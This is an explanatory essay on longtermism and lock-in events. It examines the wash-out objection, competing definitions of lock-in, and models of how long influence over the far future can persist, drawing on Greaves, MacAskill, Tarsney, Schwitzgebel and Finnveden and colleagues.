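# Lock-in events and influence over the very long-run future

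## Why most effects fade and lock-in might not

A lock-in event narrows some important feature of the long-run future, open until then, to a much smaller set of possibilities. The usual example is a world government that finds a way to stay in power indefinitely, fixes the principles it will rule by, and carries them to other stars. The idea matters because most of the people who will ever live may live in the far future, yet almost nothing anyone does today has foreseeable effects that far ahead. A lock-in event would ease this difficulty, since whoever influenced it would influence everything that came after.

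Longtermism is the view that people today should be particularly concerned with how the far future goes. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the stronger thesis that in the most important decisions people now face, effects more than a century or so away count for most. They start from how long the future could be. Recorded history covers about 5,000 years, while the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years and stars will keep forming for trillions. They then estimate the expected number of future lives by multiplying the number of lives in each scenario by the scenario's probability and adding the results. A million years on Earth at ten billion lives a century gives 10¹⁴ lives. A civilisation spread across the Milky Way gives 10³⁶, or 10⁴⁵ if minds can run on computers. The largest scenarios dominate the sum even at very low probabilities,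 so Greaves and MacAskill treat 10²⁴ as the minimum for any reasonable estimate. They also test their argument using only 10¹⁴ lives, for readers who are sceptical of scenarios involving space travel.

The size of the future alone is not a reason to choose one action over another. If, as far as anyone can tell, the next billion years would go equally well whichever of two options a government chooses now, those years give it no reason to prefer either, however many lives they contain.

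### The wash-out objection

Wash-out is the fading of an action's effects until the world is as it would have been without the action. As Greaves and MacAskill state the worry, the expected difference in value between two acts may shrink so fast with time that the near-term effects usually determine which is better. The worry is about expected differences, not actual ones. Many acts change the world forever, since even a delayed bus alters who meets whom and so who is born, but a change that is as likely to help as to harm gives no one a reason to act.

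Some of the evidence for fading comes from economists who look for lasting effects of large historical shocks. Thorstad reviews their mostly negative findings in *The scope of longtermism*. Half a century after the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, the most and least heavily bombed areas did not differ significantly in population, poverty or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Some effects may have lasted longer, such as those of the plough on the division of labour between men and women and of the slave trade on social trust in Africa. But scholars dispute many of these cases, and in most the short-term effects were about as important as the lasting ones. This evidence makes fading the sensible default, though fifty years of population figures cannot show that nothing ever lasts.

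Effects that don't fade may still cancel. Rome's destruction of Carthage surely shaped the present, but Thorstad points out that it is very hard to say even now whether it did so for good or ill. He reserves the term "washing out" for this cancelling of possible goods against possible harms, and uses "rapid diminution" for cases where the probability of a large lasting effect falls quickly as the size of the effect increases. Forecasting research also gives little reason for confidence. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney notes that experts' political and economic predictions often do little better than chance and get worse as the horizon lengthens. He knows of no body of forecasts reaching more than a century ahead from which anyone could judge accuracy at that range.

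Schwitzgebel (2023) takes the objection furthest in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, arguing that nobody can justifiably believe of any particular action available now that it will have a non-negligible positive influence in a billion years. If a good deed has an even chance of losing its good effect each century, the chance that it is still doing good after a billion years is one in 2 to the power of ten million, a number with about three million digits. The expected benefit is negligible even if 10⁴⁵ lives are at stake.

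Schwitzgebel also doubts that anyone could tell the good effects from the bad if they did survive. To show how easy it is to invent stories about the far future, he describes one in which humanity is bound to destroy itself within 10,000 years and ruin the planet for other animals. If a world with humans is worth X per year, a healthy world without them X/100, and a ruined one X/200, then over a billion years a peaceful human extinction now yields about 10 million X, compared with 5 million X if humanity continues until it destroys itself. In another story, a nuclear war frightens the survivors into caution. If the war carries a 5 percent risk of extinction but cuts the later risk from 2 percent a century to 1.9, humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years rises from 13.3 to 14.0 percent. Schwitzgebel recommends neither course, but he argues that the longtermist's story, in which preventing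 extinction now leads to ages of flourishing, has no better support than these.

He also argues that if there is any chance that the universe lasts forever and that every act has infinitely many good and bad effects, the sums used to calculate expected value are undefined. This is a problem for anyone who adds up value over all time without discounting, and believing in lock-in makes it neither better nor worse. His other two arguments bear on lock-in directly, because one assumes that effects fade at a steady rate and the other assumes that no one can judge whether a lasting effect will be good or bad.

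### Extinction, the usual exception

Most longtermists answer that at least one kind of effect does not fade. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) describe a golf ball on a windy green. The wind pushes the ball around the turf, so its position at noon is little help in predicting its position at one o'clock, but once it drops into a hole it stays there. They call such a condition a persistent state. Human extinction is the clearest example, since nobody would be left to reverse it. Human survival is also persistent, though less securely.

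The case for preventing extinction also seems to require very little judgement about the future, only that a future with people in it is better, on the whole, than an empty one. If so, small reductions in risk are worth a great deal. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that, on the low figure of 10¹⁴ future lives, cutting the risk by a millionth of one percentage point is equivalent to saving a million lives. Even Thorstad accepts that long-term effects may have rightly settled the decision to run the American programme that tracks dangerous asteroids.

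In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, MacAskill argues that extinction should not be treated as the only exception. If it were, anyone moved by the size of the future should work on survival and leave the quality of the surviving civilisation to chance. He thinks that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, the chance of another species eventually building a civilisation would be more than half. If none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would one day settle this part of the cosmos. Together, these guesses imply at most about a one in four chance that the region stays empty, so preventing extinction mostly affects who lives here. An AI takeover is an even clearer example, because the AI civilisation would probably keep growing. Calling that outcome bad for the long term means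 preferring one inhabited future to another. MacAskill sees no strong reason why people should trust themselves to make that comparison but not one between, say, a future under American hegemony and one under Chinese hegemony.

This cuts both ways. A reader who thinks such comparisons hopeless can side with Schwitzgebel and give up the exception for extinction as well.

### Influence in two steps

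Even if sceptics are right about nearly all ordinary actions, the lock-in argument requires only one kind of event whose results last. An agent could then influence the very long-run future by changing whether, when or how such an event happens in the next decades or centuries. Greaves and MacAskill make the same point about the burden of proof, arguing that the effects of many decisions may well wash out but that a society needs only one option whose effects do not. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney 2023) distinguishes this modest kind of case, which rests on small sets of risks and choices, from a more ambitious kind that finds ways to improve the far future in nearly every decision.

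The first step covers a length of time over which the sceptics partly accept prediction. Schwitzgebel thinks it reasonable to make humble conjectures about what would be good or bad for the world over a thousand years, but he resists the second step, from the event to the billion years after it.

In the world government example, a state or alliance first gains a lead over all the others and becomes a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) introduced this term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a democracy, a dictatorship or a machine. Its founders then write a constitution that sets down their values (the goals and principles the singleton is to act on) and any rules for revising them. They hand enforcement to artificial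 general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. In MacAskill's version, the AGI's goal is to uphold the constitution. The founders store copies of the AGI in several places in case of accident, and can reload the original to check whether later systems have strayed from that goal.

Ships leave for other stars only then, all under the same constitution. The order matters because, by Bostrom's definition, a government of the Earth is not a singleton if there are independent colonies within reach. The civilisation eventually reaches technological maturity, when it has invented all the major technologies, and from then on no new invention can upset the arrangement.

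Suppose that in the years before the founding, two draft constitutions, A and B, are in contention, and a campaign raises the chance of A from 50 to 51 percent. Let V(A) and V(B) be the expected value of everything that follows each. The campaign is then worth 0.01 × (V(A) − V(B)). That value is small if the constitution lasts ten years, but enormous if it lasts as long as civilisation does, even though the campaign used only an ordinary amount of political influence.

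Nothing in history has lasted on that scale, so one might expect that nothing will. MacAskill replies that a roulette wheel is wildly unpredictable while it spins, yet the ball still ends in a single slot. The comparison shows only that past turmoil does not prove future turmoil. Friction stops the wheel, and the argument needs a similar reason for history to settle. MacAskill suggests an end to the main causes of change so far, which are the deaths of rulers, successors with different views, inventions that overturn old powers, and invasions by outsiders. AGI and the technologies it might bring could remove each of these causes, which is why the argument's main advocates rely so much on AI. Schwitzgebel is unpersuaded, suggesting that a system rigid enough to keep its values fixed might be too rigid to survive surprises, and that creative, intelligent descendants are unlikely to stay bound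 by their ancestors' values.

### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the case for trying to influence the far future through a lock-in event has five premises.

1. **A lock-in event is possible.** This is false if no technology or institution could ever halt the usual turnover of power and values.
2. **Its result would last.** This is false if values drift, rulers fall or rivals appear soon enough that the world ends up where it was going anyway.
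3. **Which result occurs is still open.** This is false if competition, a general convergence on the same values, or something that has already happened makes one outcome all but certain.
4. **Present action can shift the odds.** This is false if the event is so distant that today's efforts fade before it arrives, or if the people who will decide it are out of reach.
5. **Someone acting now can judge the direction of the shift.** This is false if, on all the evidence available, a given effort is as likely to bring about the worse result as the better one.

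If all five hold, some people alive now can predictably make the very long-run future better, and by other means than preventing extinction.

The second premise also requires the alternative to last, a condition Tarsney calls complement persistence. Suppose that constitution B, the worse one, would have collapsed after five hundred years and given way to A. Then the campaign for A gains only five hundred years of better government, even if A lasts for a million. A very long-run benefit therefore requires both that the good order endure and that the bad order it displaces would have endured or led to something else that did.

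One of the last two premises concerns power and the other knowledge. Tarsney thinks lack of knowledge is a much more serious problem than lack of power. An ordinary person who somehow knew the true chances of every outcome could write a book of instructions for the world's key decision-makers, and include enough new theorems and accurate predictions to persuade them to follow it. Real people have no way of knowing what to put in the book. Tarsney applies the same point to lock-in. Some features of institutions or values may be malleable now and fixed later, but we may understand too little about how societies change to tell which ones. A reformer could then spend a lifetime working on a feature that would never become fixed.

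The premises need not be certain. If each had an even chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be a one-in-thirty-two chance that all five were true. That is low, but far higher than the odds in Schwitzgebel's century-by-century sum, and such a chance of affecting everything that follows would be hard to ignore. A sceptic therefore has to show that at least one premise is very unlikely to be true, or that the shift anyone could bring about is minute. MacAskill, by contrast, expects the variance in the value of the future, roughly the spread between how well and how badly it might go, to fall by about a third this century as events settle part of the question. He attributes most of that fall to things other than extinction or an AI takeover. The figure is his own judgement. Someone who doubted only the second premise, and thought that every constitution eventually fails,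 could accept everything he says about this century's upheavals and still expect their effects to fade.

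## What counts as a lock-in event

All five premises depend on what counts as a lock-in event, and writers disagree about that. Some mean a condition nobody can escape, some a ruler whose values never change, and others a moment that settles how something will eventually turn out. A loose definition makes the argument look stronger than it is. For example, if any result that lasts forever counted, so would a permanent law that would have passed a few years later anyway, even though its campaigners changed only those few years.

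### A condition nobody can change

In *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's long-term future, Ord (2020) describes lock-in as making key aspects of a civilisation's future "almost impossible to change". The *Value lock-in* page on the EA Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, similarly defines value lock-in as a state in which no one can any longer alter the values that determine the long-term future.

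These definitions capture much of what people fear about lock-in, since the subjects of a permanent tyranny may want to end it but be unable to. But it is hard to say whose ability to end it should count. A dictator with an automated police force could end the regime with a single order, even if no one else could. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) avoids such definitions because they depend on specifying who has which options, which is often difficult, especially for agents designed to dislike certain changes.

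The AGI in the world government example may control every computer that stores the constitution, and so have the means to rewrite it, but it never will, because its goal is to uphold the constitution. Whether it is "able" to make the change depends on how we define the word, and the answer doesn't affect what happens over the next million years.

MacAskill raises the same objection about human rulers. People in power might be able to change their views and remake society but never do so, and he regards such cases as central to lock-in. Ord's categories also seem to require a looser reading. One is a dystopia that its inhabitants want, although it falls far short of what they could have had. Only their own wishes stop them from changing it, so "almost impossible" here seems to mean that they almost certainly won't.

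In *Value lock-in notes*, Riedel (2021) counts values as locked in if they are held by an AGI singleton and don't change over time. The lock-in is global if it applies to all life that originated on Earth. This definition is easier to apply than Ord's and fits the world government example exactly. However, it works better as a description of one way lock-in could happen than as a general definition, because it leaves out extinction, immortal human rulers and a permanent balance among several powers, and doesn't address whether the singleton could have had different values.

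### A condition the world stays in

Greaves and MacAskill treat each possible state of the world at a single moment, down to the finest detail, as a point in a space, and history as a path through that space. In the 2019 version of their paper, an attractor state is a set of these points that the world tends to stay in for an extremely long time once it enters. The 2021 version calls this a "persistent state" and requires that the expected time in the set be extremely long. Neither definition mentions rulers or technology.

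The two wordings can give different answers about a precarious regime. Suppose a new empire has a 99 percent chance of falling within a century and a 1 percent chance of lasting a trillion years. It doesn't tend to last, but its expected duration is about ten billion years. Anyone comparing the expected value of different futures has to take that small chance into account, so the later wording suits the argument better.

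Greaves and MacAskill hold that influence requires two persistent states that differ significantly in value. It also requires that the world is not yet in either state but might soon settle into one, and that people can still steer it towards the better one. The better state doesn't have to be the best possible.

The definition doesn't say how to choose the set A. The set of all states in which the Milky Way exists is extremely persistent, but nobody would call it a lock-in. MacAskill notes a similar problem with any definition based on a persisting state. If the description of the state is coarse enough, a free and happy society that is still experimenting counts as a single lasting state, even though its future is open. If the description is too fine, a permanent cycle of boom and bust doesn't count, because something is always changing. Climate change is hard to classify for a different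 reason. Greaves and MacAskill list it as a possible example, but they are unsure whether the main harm would be a permanently worse climate or a costly period of adaptation that eventually ends.

*How can we influence the long-term future?* (Baumann, 2019) describes history as a continuous change in the relative power of different value systems, which may one day reach a steady state. In one possible steady state, a single actor holds all power, perhaps on behalf of a negotiated compromise. In another, several stable centres of power hold different values and either cooperate or come into conflict. If they cooperated fully by jointly pursuing a compromise, Baumann would treat the result as equivalent to a single actor with those compromise values. Extinction is also a steady state, because it leaves no one to shape the universe.

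Unlike Riedel's account, Baumann's allows for lock-in without a single ruler. But it still describes the steady state that history eventually reaches, and the decisive moment may come much earlier. MacAskill gives the example of two futures, one under American hegemony and one under Chinese. Either country's system of government might change dramatically over the centuries, so neither future would be a steady state. The expected value of the far future might still depend on which country had become the hegemon.

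### A fall in uncertainty

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in by comparing what is uncertain before and after a given time. They say that an important feature of humanity's long-term future is locked in at a time if:

- before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run;
- after that time, the uncertainty is significantly smaller, and far fewer possibilities have a non-trivial probability.

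Global value lock-in is the special case in which the feature is the values of those in power. Before the lock-in, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it. A permanent lock-in lasts until the civilisation ends. Finnveden and colleagues also use the term for a lock-in that ends sooner, if it lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects the value of the long-run future. Their example is one that lasts a billion years, until the civilisation meets aliens.

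This definition needs an account of whose uncertainty matters. If it were the uncertainty of people alive at the time, a scientist could lock in the future just by discovering where it was already heading. If it were the uncertainty of a being who knew everything, and the laws of nature were deterministic, there would never be any uncertainty to reduce.

Finnveden and colleagues define stability using what they call pseudo-objective probability. They imagine an observer who knows far more than anyone now alive and has watched the histories of millions of civilisations similar to ours. The observer still treats some things as random, such as the weather or the exact DNA of people not yet born. An institution is very stable if the observer would give it a very high probability of lasting a very long time.

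Ordinary people can then be uncertain about what the observer would say. Suppose a new constitution has either a robust design, which survives a million years in 99 percent of comparable civilisations, or a fragile one, which survives in 1 percent. Someone who thinks the two equally likely should give the constitution a 50 percent chance of lasting and a 50 percent chance of being very stable. A constitution whose survival depends on a million years of unpredictable weather might have the same 50 percent chance of lasting but no chance of being very stable, because even the observer couldn't tell whether it would last.

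The approach assumes that, beyond some point, more information barely improves predictions, as seems to be the case for weather forecasts years ahead. If more information could always improve predictions a little, there would be no natural cutoff, and the date of a lock-in would depend on how much the observer knew.

MacAskill calls this the best definition of lock-in he knows of, but he finds the term awkward. The definition doesn't specify how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant", so no clear line separates lock-in from other effects that depend on the course of history. He prefers to ask whether an effect shows persistent path-dependence, which requires what he calls contingency (the effect could easily have failed to occur if history had gone differently), persistence (it lasts in expectation for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime) and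 significance (it predictably changes the expected value of civilisation even in the very distant future).

Persistent path-dependence includes effects too small to count as lock-in. An election that permanently raised the chance of a democratic future from 50 to 60 percent would leave every possibility open but could meet all three conditions. MacAskill reports that talk of lock-in confused readers of his drafts, and worries that it leads people to underestimate what they could achieve through partial changes.

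### Six hard cases

The table below applies each definition to the same six cases. For every case except the ban, we assume that things could have gone differently and that the result affects the value of the future.

| Case | Almost impossible to change | AGI singleton with stable values | Attractor state | Steady state | Fall in uncertainty | Persistent path-dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
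| Human extinction | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rulers who could change course but never will | No | If the ruler is an AGI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A society that has reflected for centuries and is unlikely to change its mind | No | If an AGI governs it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A permanent cycle of boom and bust | If no one can end it | No | Yes | If the balance of power holds | Yes | Yes |
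| Settlement waves that make world coordination impossible | Yes | No | Yes | If the new powers are stable | Yes | Yes |
| A permanent ban that was coming anyway | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Whether extinction counts as a lock-in event depends on which feature of the future is in question. The death of the last human settles whether there will be humans, but if MacAskill is right that another species or aliens might take humanity's place, it leaves open whether anyone will live in this part of the galaxy.

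The case of the rulers counts as lock-in only if they will never change course. MacAskill points out that a new world dictator might still give up power or think hard about how to use it. The seizure of power and the lock-in of values would then be separate events, perhaps decades apart, and what happened between them might still matter a good deal.

Ord's definition works best for the reflective society. Its members can still change their minds, so it seems wrong to class them with a dictator who fixed the first idea that came to mind. Finnveden and colleagues admit that their definition doesn't distinguish the two, but they allow an institution to be stable against some things and not others, which helps describe the difference. The dictator's values would survive even a decisive argument against them, while the reflective society's values are safe from coups and accidents but open to argument.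 The society's values are likely to last because it has already considered most of the arguments.

A cycle of boom and bust fits inside an attractor state if the set A includes both phases. On the uncertainty definition, the cycle counts as lock-in if the range of possible futures has narrowed to this pattern, even if nobody knows whether a given century will be a boom or a bust. Whether the cycle is a steady state in Baumann's sense depends on whether power shifts between value systems during it.

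In the settlement case from Finnveden and colleagues, many independent groups send colonists in different directions, after which no singleton or other form of global coordination is ever feasible. This fixes one important feature of the future, but others may become more uncertain because each wave of settlers can develop its own values. The settlement is therefore a lock-in event but not a global value lock-in, and it may even make a global value lock-in less likely.

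A ban on battery cages for hens shows most clearly why permanence is not enough to make a change a lock-in event. Suppose a campaign persuades a government to pass the ban, the ban lasts forever, and the same ban would have passed five years later without the campaign. The campaign spares hens five years in cages, even though the ban is permanent. The well-informed observer would have expected the ban all along, so its passage doesn't reduce uncertainty about the long run, even if the campaigners were unsure of winning. The ban is an attractor state but a world without it is not, so the campaigners were not choosing between two lasting conditions.

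Bringing something forward can occasionally be very valuable without any lock-in. Greaves and MacAskill consider an action that brings all future progress forward by a year. If history ends at the same date, the gain is one year at the final level of value minus one year at the present level. They calculate that if civilisation ends with 10¹⁷ people whose lives are ten times as good as today's, an extra year like that would contain over 100,000 times the value of the entire lives of everyone now alive. If faster progress also brought the end forward by a year, the gain would disappear. For the hens, conditions stop improving once the ban passes, so the gain is only five better years.

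### Catastrophe, stagnation and convergence

A lock-in event can make the future somewhat worse, or better, without destroying most of its value. It therefore need not be an existential catastrophe, which means the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. The two are easy to confuse, and Ord sorts existential catastrophes by what gets locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form.

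*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) illustrates this with a choice about world government. Advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 percent to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian rule and lower the value of civilisation at all future times by 5 percent. Let P be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if there is none. If x is an action and b is the baseline of doing nothing, the impact of x is

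(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

If K_b is 1, extinction is worth zero, and we ignore all other risks, the world government adds 0.01 in value by preventing extinction and removes 0.05 by making survival worth less, for a net change of −0.04. Someone who cared only about avoiding existential catastrophe would still choose the world government.

Bostrom has suggested that such cases might be rare because likely futures may fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. A lock-in would then matter only if it moved the world from one kind of future to the other. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that groups with different values may divide the resources of space. Even if only one way of using those resources is any good, the share used well could be anything from almost none to almost all, and a lock-in could raise or lower that share slightly.

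Stagnation is one way to make a lock-in last. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could give up growth and new technology to do so. But a society can stop inventing for a thousand years and then start again without having locked anything in, and a singleton could keep its values fixed while its science advanced. Stagnating too early also limits how long a lock-in can last, since a civilisation that never learns to leave the Earth cannot outlast it.

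Lock-in also differs from an outcome that was going to happen anyway. Finnveden and colleagues list several views on which the long-run future is already more or less determined. Humanity may be almost certain to die out within a million years, Darwinian pressure may drive intelligent life towards maximal reproduction, or moral reflection may reliably lead intelligent life to some higher goal. On another view, nothing is ever determined, and no one will ever be able to predict what intelligent beings will choose over the following thousand years. They argue instead that the future is open now and could settle in many ways, depending on what happens early on. They still think one could reasonably argue that any of the predetermined outcomes is probable.

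Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, complains that MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* fails to distinguish two ways values could stop changing. An immortal power with stable values might take over the world and prevent any deviation from them, or competition between evolving agents in a stable universe might make the fittest values the most common. A takeover is a lock-in if a different winner would have imposed different values, but competition is not a lock-in if it would favour the same values from any starting point, because that outcome was already going to happen. An earlier event could still be a lock-in if it decided which values competition would reward and could have gone differently.

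### Good, bad and neutral lock-in

The uncertainty definition doesn't imply that lock-in is bad. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it might be good to secure basic human rights for a very long time, and that some stability may be necessary to prevent bad values from ever being locked in. In his book, MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox, because people would have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson objects that a central authority strong enough to do this would be dangerous, because it could end up imposing the uniformity it was meant to prevent.

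Finnveden and colleagues find it plausible that a good institution would resist all changes except those made through a few approved routes, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. But they note that building one might require some of the same procedures as locking in a fixed set of values. Permanent features of civilisation can also be neutral. If every future settlement counted its years from the same date forever, hardly anyone would be better or worse off, so the calendar would fail MacAskill's condition of significance.

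From here on, a lock-in event is an event after which the well-informed observer would see a much smaller set of possible outcomes for some important feature of the long-run future that had been uncertain until then. The event may be gradual, as when a government makes itself slightly more secure each decade and no single date marks the change. Global value lock-in is a lock-in event after which all powerful actors hold values from a narrow set and are very unlikely to adopt values outside it for at least millions of years. These definitions leave open whether a lock-in is good and whether anyone alive now can affect it.

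## The arithmetic of lasting influence

Comparing an ordinary reform with an attempt to influence a lock-in event requires separate estimates of how good a change is, how long it lasts, and how much of it would not have happened otherwise. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) defines these quantities so that multiplying them gives the value an event adds.

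### Significance, persistence and contingency

Let V be the total value that some feature of the world contributes if the event happens, and T the length of time the feature is present. Let ΔV and ΔT be the differences the event makes to V and T, compared with what would have happened without it. Then:

- significance = ΔV / ΔT, the average value per unit of added time;
- persistence = T;
- contingency = ΔT / T, the share of the feature's duration that depends on the event.

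ΔV is the product of significance, persistence and contingency. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, a feature would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods. The event makes it present in all four periods instead of only the second and third. Persistence is therefore 4, contingency is 1/2 because two of the four periods depend on the event, and significance is 9/2 because those two periods add nine units. Their product is 9, which matches the sum of the values added in the first and last periods, 1 + 8.

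Suppose a campaign wins the ban on battery cages five years early, and the ban lasts a million years. Its contingency is five in a million, and multiplying that by its persistence gives five years of better conditions. If the ban lasted a billion years, its persistence would be a thousand times greater and its contingency a thousand times smaller, so the campaign would be worth the same.

When the outcome is uncertain, expected values take the place of V and T. Suppose constitution A and its alternative, B, would each last a million years if adopted. A campaign that raises the chance of A from 50 to 51 percent raises A's expected duration from 500,000 years to 510,000. The contingency is only about 2 percent, but the campaign's expected value equals that of having A instead of B for 10,000 years.

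MacAskill and colleagues warn against averaging each factor separately and then multiplying the averages. For example, a new regime might be equally likely to be humane and last a thousand years or cruel and last a million. If a humane year is worth +1 and a cruel year −1, the average value per year is zero. Multiplying that by the average duration also gives zero, which suggests the regime doesn't matter. But its expected value is about −500,000, because the cruel version lasts so much longer. Assessing a lock-in therefore requires asking whether the most durable arrangements would also be the worst.

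### How long an effect survives

Suppose an effect has the same small chance d of ending each year, either because it is reversed or because the same change would have happened by then anyway. The probability that it lasts T years is (1 − d)^T, which is very close to exp(−dT) when d is small. On average, the effect lasts 1/d years.

| Yearly chance of coming undone | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 1 million years | Survives 1 billion years |
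|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 2 in a billion | practically never | practically never |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | practically never | practically never |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 37% | practically never |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.99% | 90% | practically never |
| 1 in a billion | almost certainly | 99.9% | 37% |

An extinction risk that seems negligible over a lifetime can make extinction almost certain over a billion years. *The expected value of the long-term future* (Sittler, 2018) considers a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction each century. A billion years contains ten million centuries, so the chance of surviving them all would be about 1 in 22,000.

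The formula assumes that d stays constant, and Sittler describes two pictures of risk that affect whether this is plausible. If a few causes produce most of the danger, a civilisation that has lasted a thousand centuries has probably dealt with them, and its risk should be falling. But if each new technology brings its own danger, past survival is less reassuring. Even if the number of technologies is finite, there could be too many to survive. If 500 of them each carried an independent 1 percent risk of extinction, the chance of surviving them all would be under 0.7 percent.

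Uncertainty about d also makes long survival more likely than the average rate would suggest, because, as Tarsney points out, every year without a reversal is evidence that the rate is low. Suppose d is equally likely to be one in a thousand or one in ten million. The chance of lasting a million years is then about 45 percent, nearly all of it from the possibility that d is one in ten million. If d were instead known to equal the average of the two rates, about one in two thousand, the chance would be almost zero.

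The rate could also fall because people work to reduce it. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes a world government that is very likely to hold power for ten years, uses them to secure the next twenty, and uses those to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". To rule indefinitely, the government would also need its risk of failure per term to shrink quickly, even as the terms get longer. If each term carried a 10 percent risk, the government would have about a 17 percent chance of surviving the seventeen terms needed to last a million years. If the risk halved with each term, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, it would have about an 81 percent chance of never falling.

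Some effects last without lock-in. Tarsney imagines a society whose moral values take random steps, up or down with equal probability. Moving it one step up today improves its expected position by one step at every later date, though the society never settles anywhere. For such an effect to fade, something has to pull the society back towards where it would have been. Most of the literature, including Tarsney's own model, deals instead with attempts to put the world into a better state and keep it there.

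### Surviving until the event

A lock-in event changes the rate at which effects are undone. Sittler works through a similar change in extinction risk, from 10 percent a century for the first thousand years to 0.1 percent a century afterward. Humanity has only about a 35 percent chance of surviving until the drop, but its expected future is about 350 centuries, compared with nine if the risk never fell. Halving the risk in the present century adds nearly twenty centuries to the expected future, compared with half a century if the risk otherwise stayed at 10 percent. The later drop therefore makes halving today's risk about forty times as valuable.

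Influence over a lock-in faces the same difficulty, which a two-stage model can illustrate. The numbers below are chosen to show how the model works and are not estimates. Suppose a lock-in event arrives at a constant yearly rate a, and present influence disappears at a constant yearly rate d. The chance that the event arrives around year t while the influence is still intact is proportional to a × exp(−at) × exp(−dt). Adding this up over all years gives

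chance that influence survives until the event = a / (a + d).

The chance that lock-in happens before the influence ends is the rate of lock-in divided by the sum of the two rates, or a/(a + d). If lock-in takes 100 years on average (a = 1/100) and influence lasts 50 years on average (d = 1/50), the chance is one third. If lock-in instead takes 10,000 years on average, the chance is about 0.5 percent.

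Two more factors complete the calculation. Let s be the shift in the odds of the better outcome if the influence is still intact at the event, and let h be the yearly chance that the result comes undone afterwards. The action then raises the probability that the better outcome is in place T years after the event by

s × a / (a + d) × exp(−hT),

assuming that the worse outcome would have lasted at least as long. With a shift of one percentage point, a 100-year average wait, and a one-in-a-million yearly chance of reversal, the action has about a 1 in 800 chance of making the difference a million years later. With a 10,000-year wait, the chance is about 1 in 55,000.

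When the wait is long compared with the life of the influence, shortening it matters as much as making the result more durable. The result lasts 1/h years on average after the event, and a/(a + d) is close to a/d, so the expected number of better years is about s × a/(d × h). A wait ten times longer therefore cancels the benefit of a result that lasts ten times longer. Cutting a 10,000-year wait to 1,000 years would gain about as much as making the result last ten million years instead of one million. Making the influence last longer would help in the same way, since only the ratio of a to d matters. There is less to gain from shortening a wait that is already short. If influence lasts 50 years on average, cutting the wait from ten years to one raises the chance of surviving it only from 83 to 98 percent.

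MacAskill suggests that the American founders may turn out to have had this kind of influence. Their constitution has helped liberal values survive for over 250 years. If the United States leads the development of superintelligence and builds those values into institutions that AGI enforces, the founders will have helped steer the long-term future. But this is a single case chosen in hindsight, and at a yearly loss rate of 1 in 50, fewer than 1 percent of efforts would last 250 years.

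The simple formula can overestimate the chance that influence lasts until lock-in. If lock-in were certain to come in exactly 100 years, influence with an average life of 50 years would have a 14 percent chance of lasting until then, compared with one third when the date is random, because a random date may come early. The formula also treats the arrival of lock-in and the loss of influence as independent. But a war of conquest that creates a singleton, for example, might also destroy the laws and institutions through which earlier reformers hoped to influence it.

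### Must a society lock in eventually?

Some writers think lock-in of some kind is close to inevitable, given enough time. Finnveden and colleagues argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that if a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it should eventually enter one. Tomasik compares a stable state to a hole that a golf ball eventually falls into in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, but he adds that the ball might never fall in, that something might easily knock it out again, and that someone might destroy the course.

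If the yearly chance of entering a stable state is 1 in 10,000, the chance that a society has not entered one after 100,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. But the argument depends on the chance not dwindling. If it were 1 percent this century and halved every century after that, the total chance of ever entering a stable state would stay below 2 percent. Finnveden and colleagues have a good reply, which is that if many stable states are fairly likely now and later become permanently unlikely, something must have stabilised the world enough to rule them out. That would itself be a modest lock-in, though it might leave most questions about values open.

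The argument also requires the society to enter stable states at a much higher rate than it leaves them. If it enters at rate a and leaves at rate b, it spends a share a/(a + b) of its time in stable states over the long run. If the two rates are equal, the share is half, which is too low to call the society settled. If it takes about 10,000 years on average to enter a stable state and about a million to leave one, the share is 99 percent. Yet over 100 million years the society would still leave about a hundred times, perhaps returning to different values each time. For a particular set of values to last, the exit rate must also be low enough that the society is unlikely to leave during the whole period.

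Even if lock-in is certain to happen eventually, people alive today may have no influence on it. If the chance of entering lock-in is 1 in 10,000 each year and influence lasts 50 years on average, lock-in is nearly certain within 100,000 years, but present influence has only about a 0.5 percent chance of lasting until it happens. The eventual-entry argument supports the claim that lock-in will happen, but it doesn't address whether present influence will last until then.

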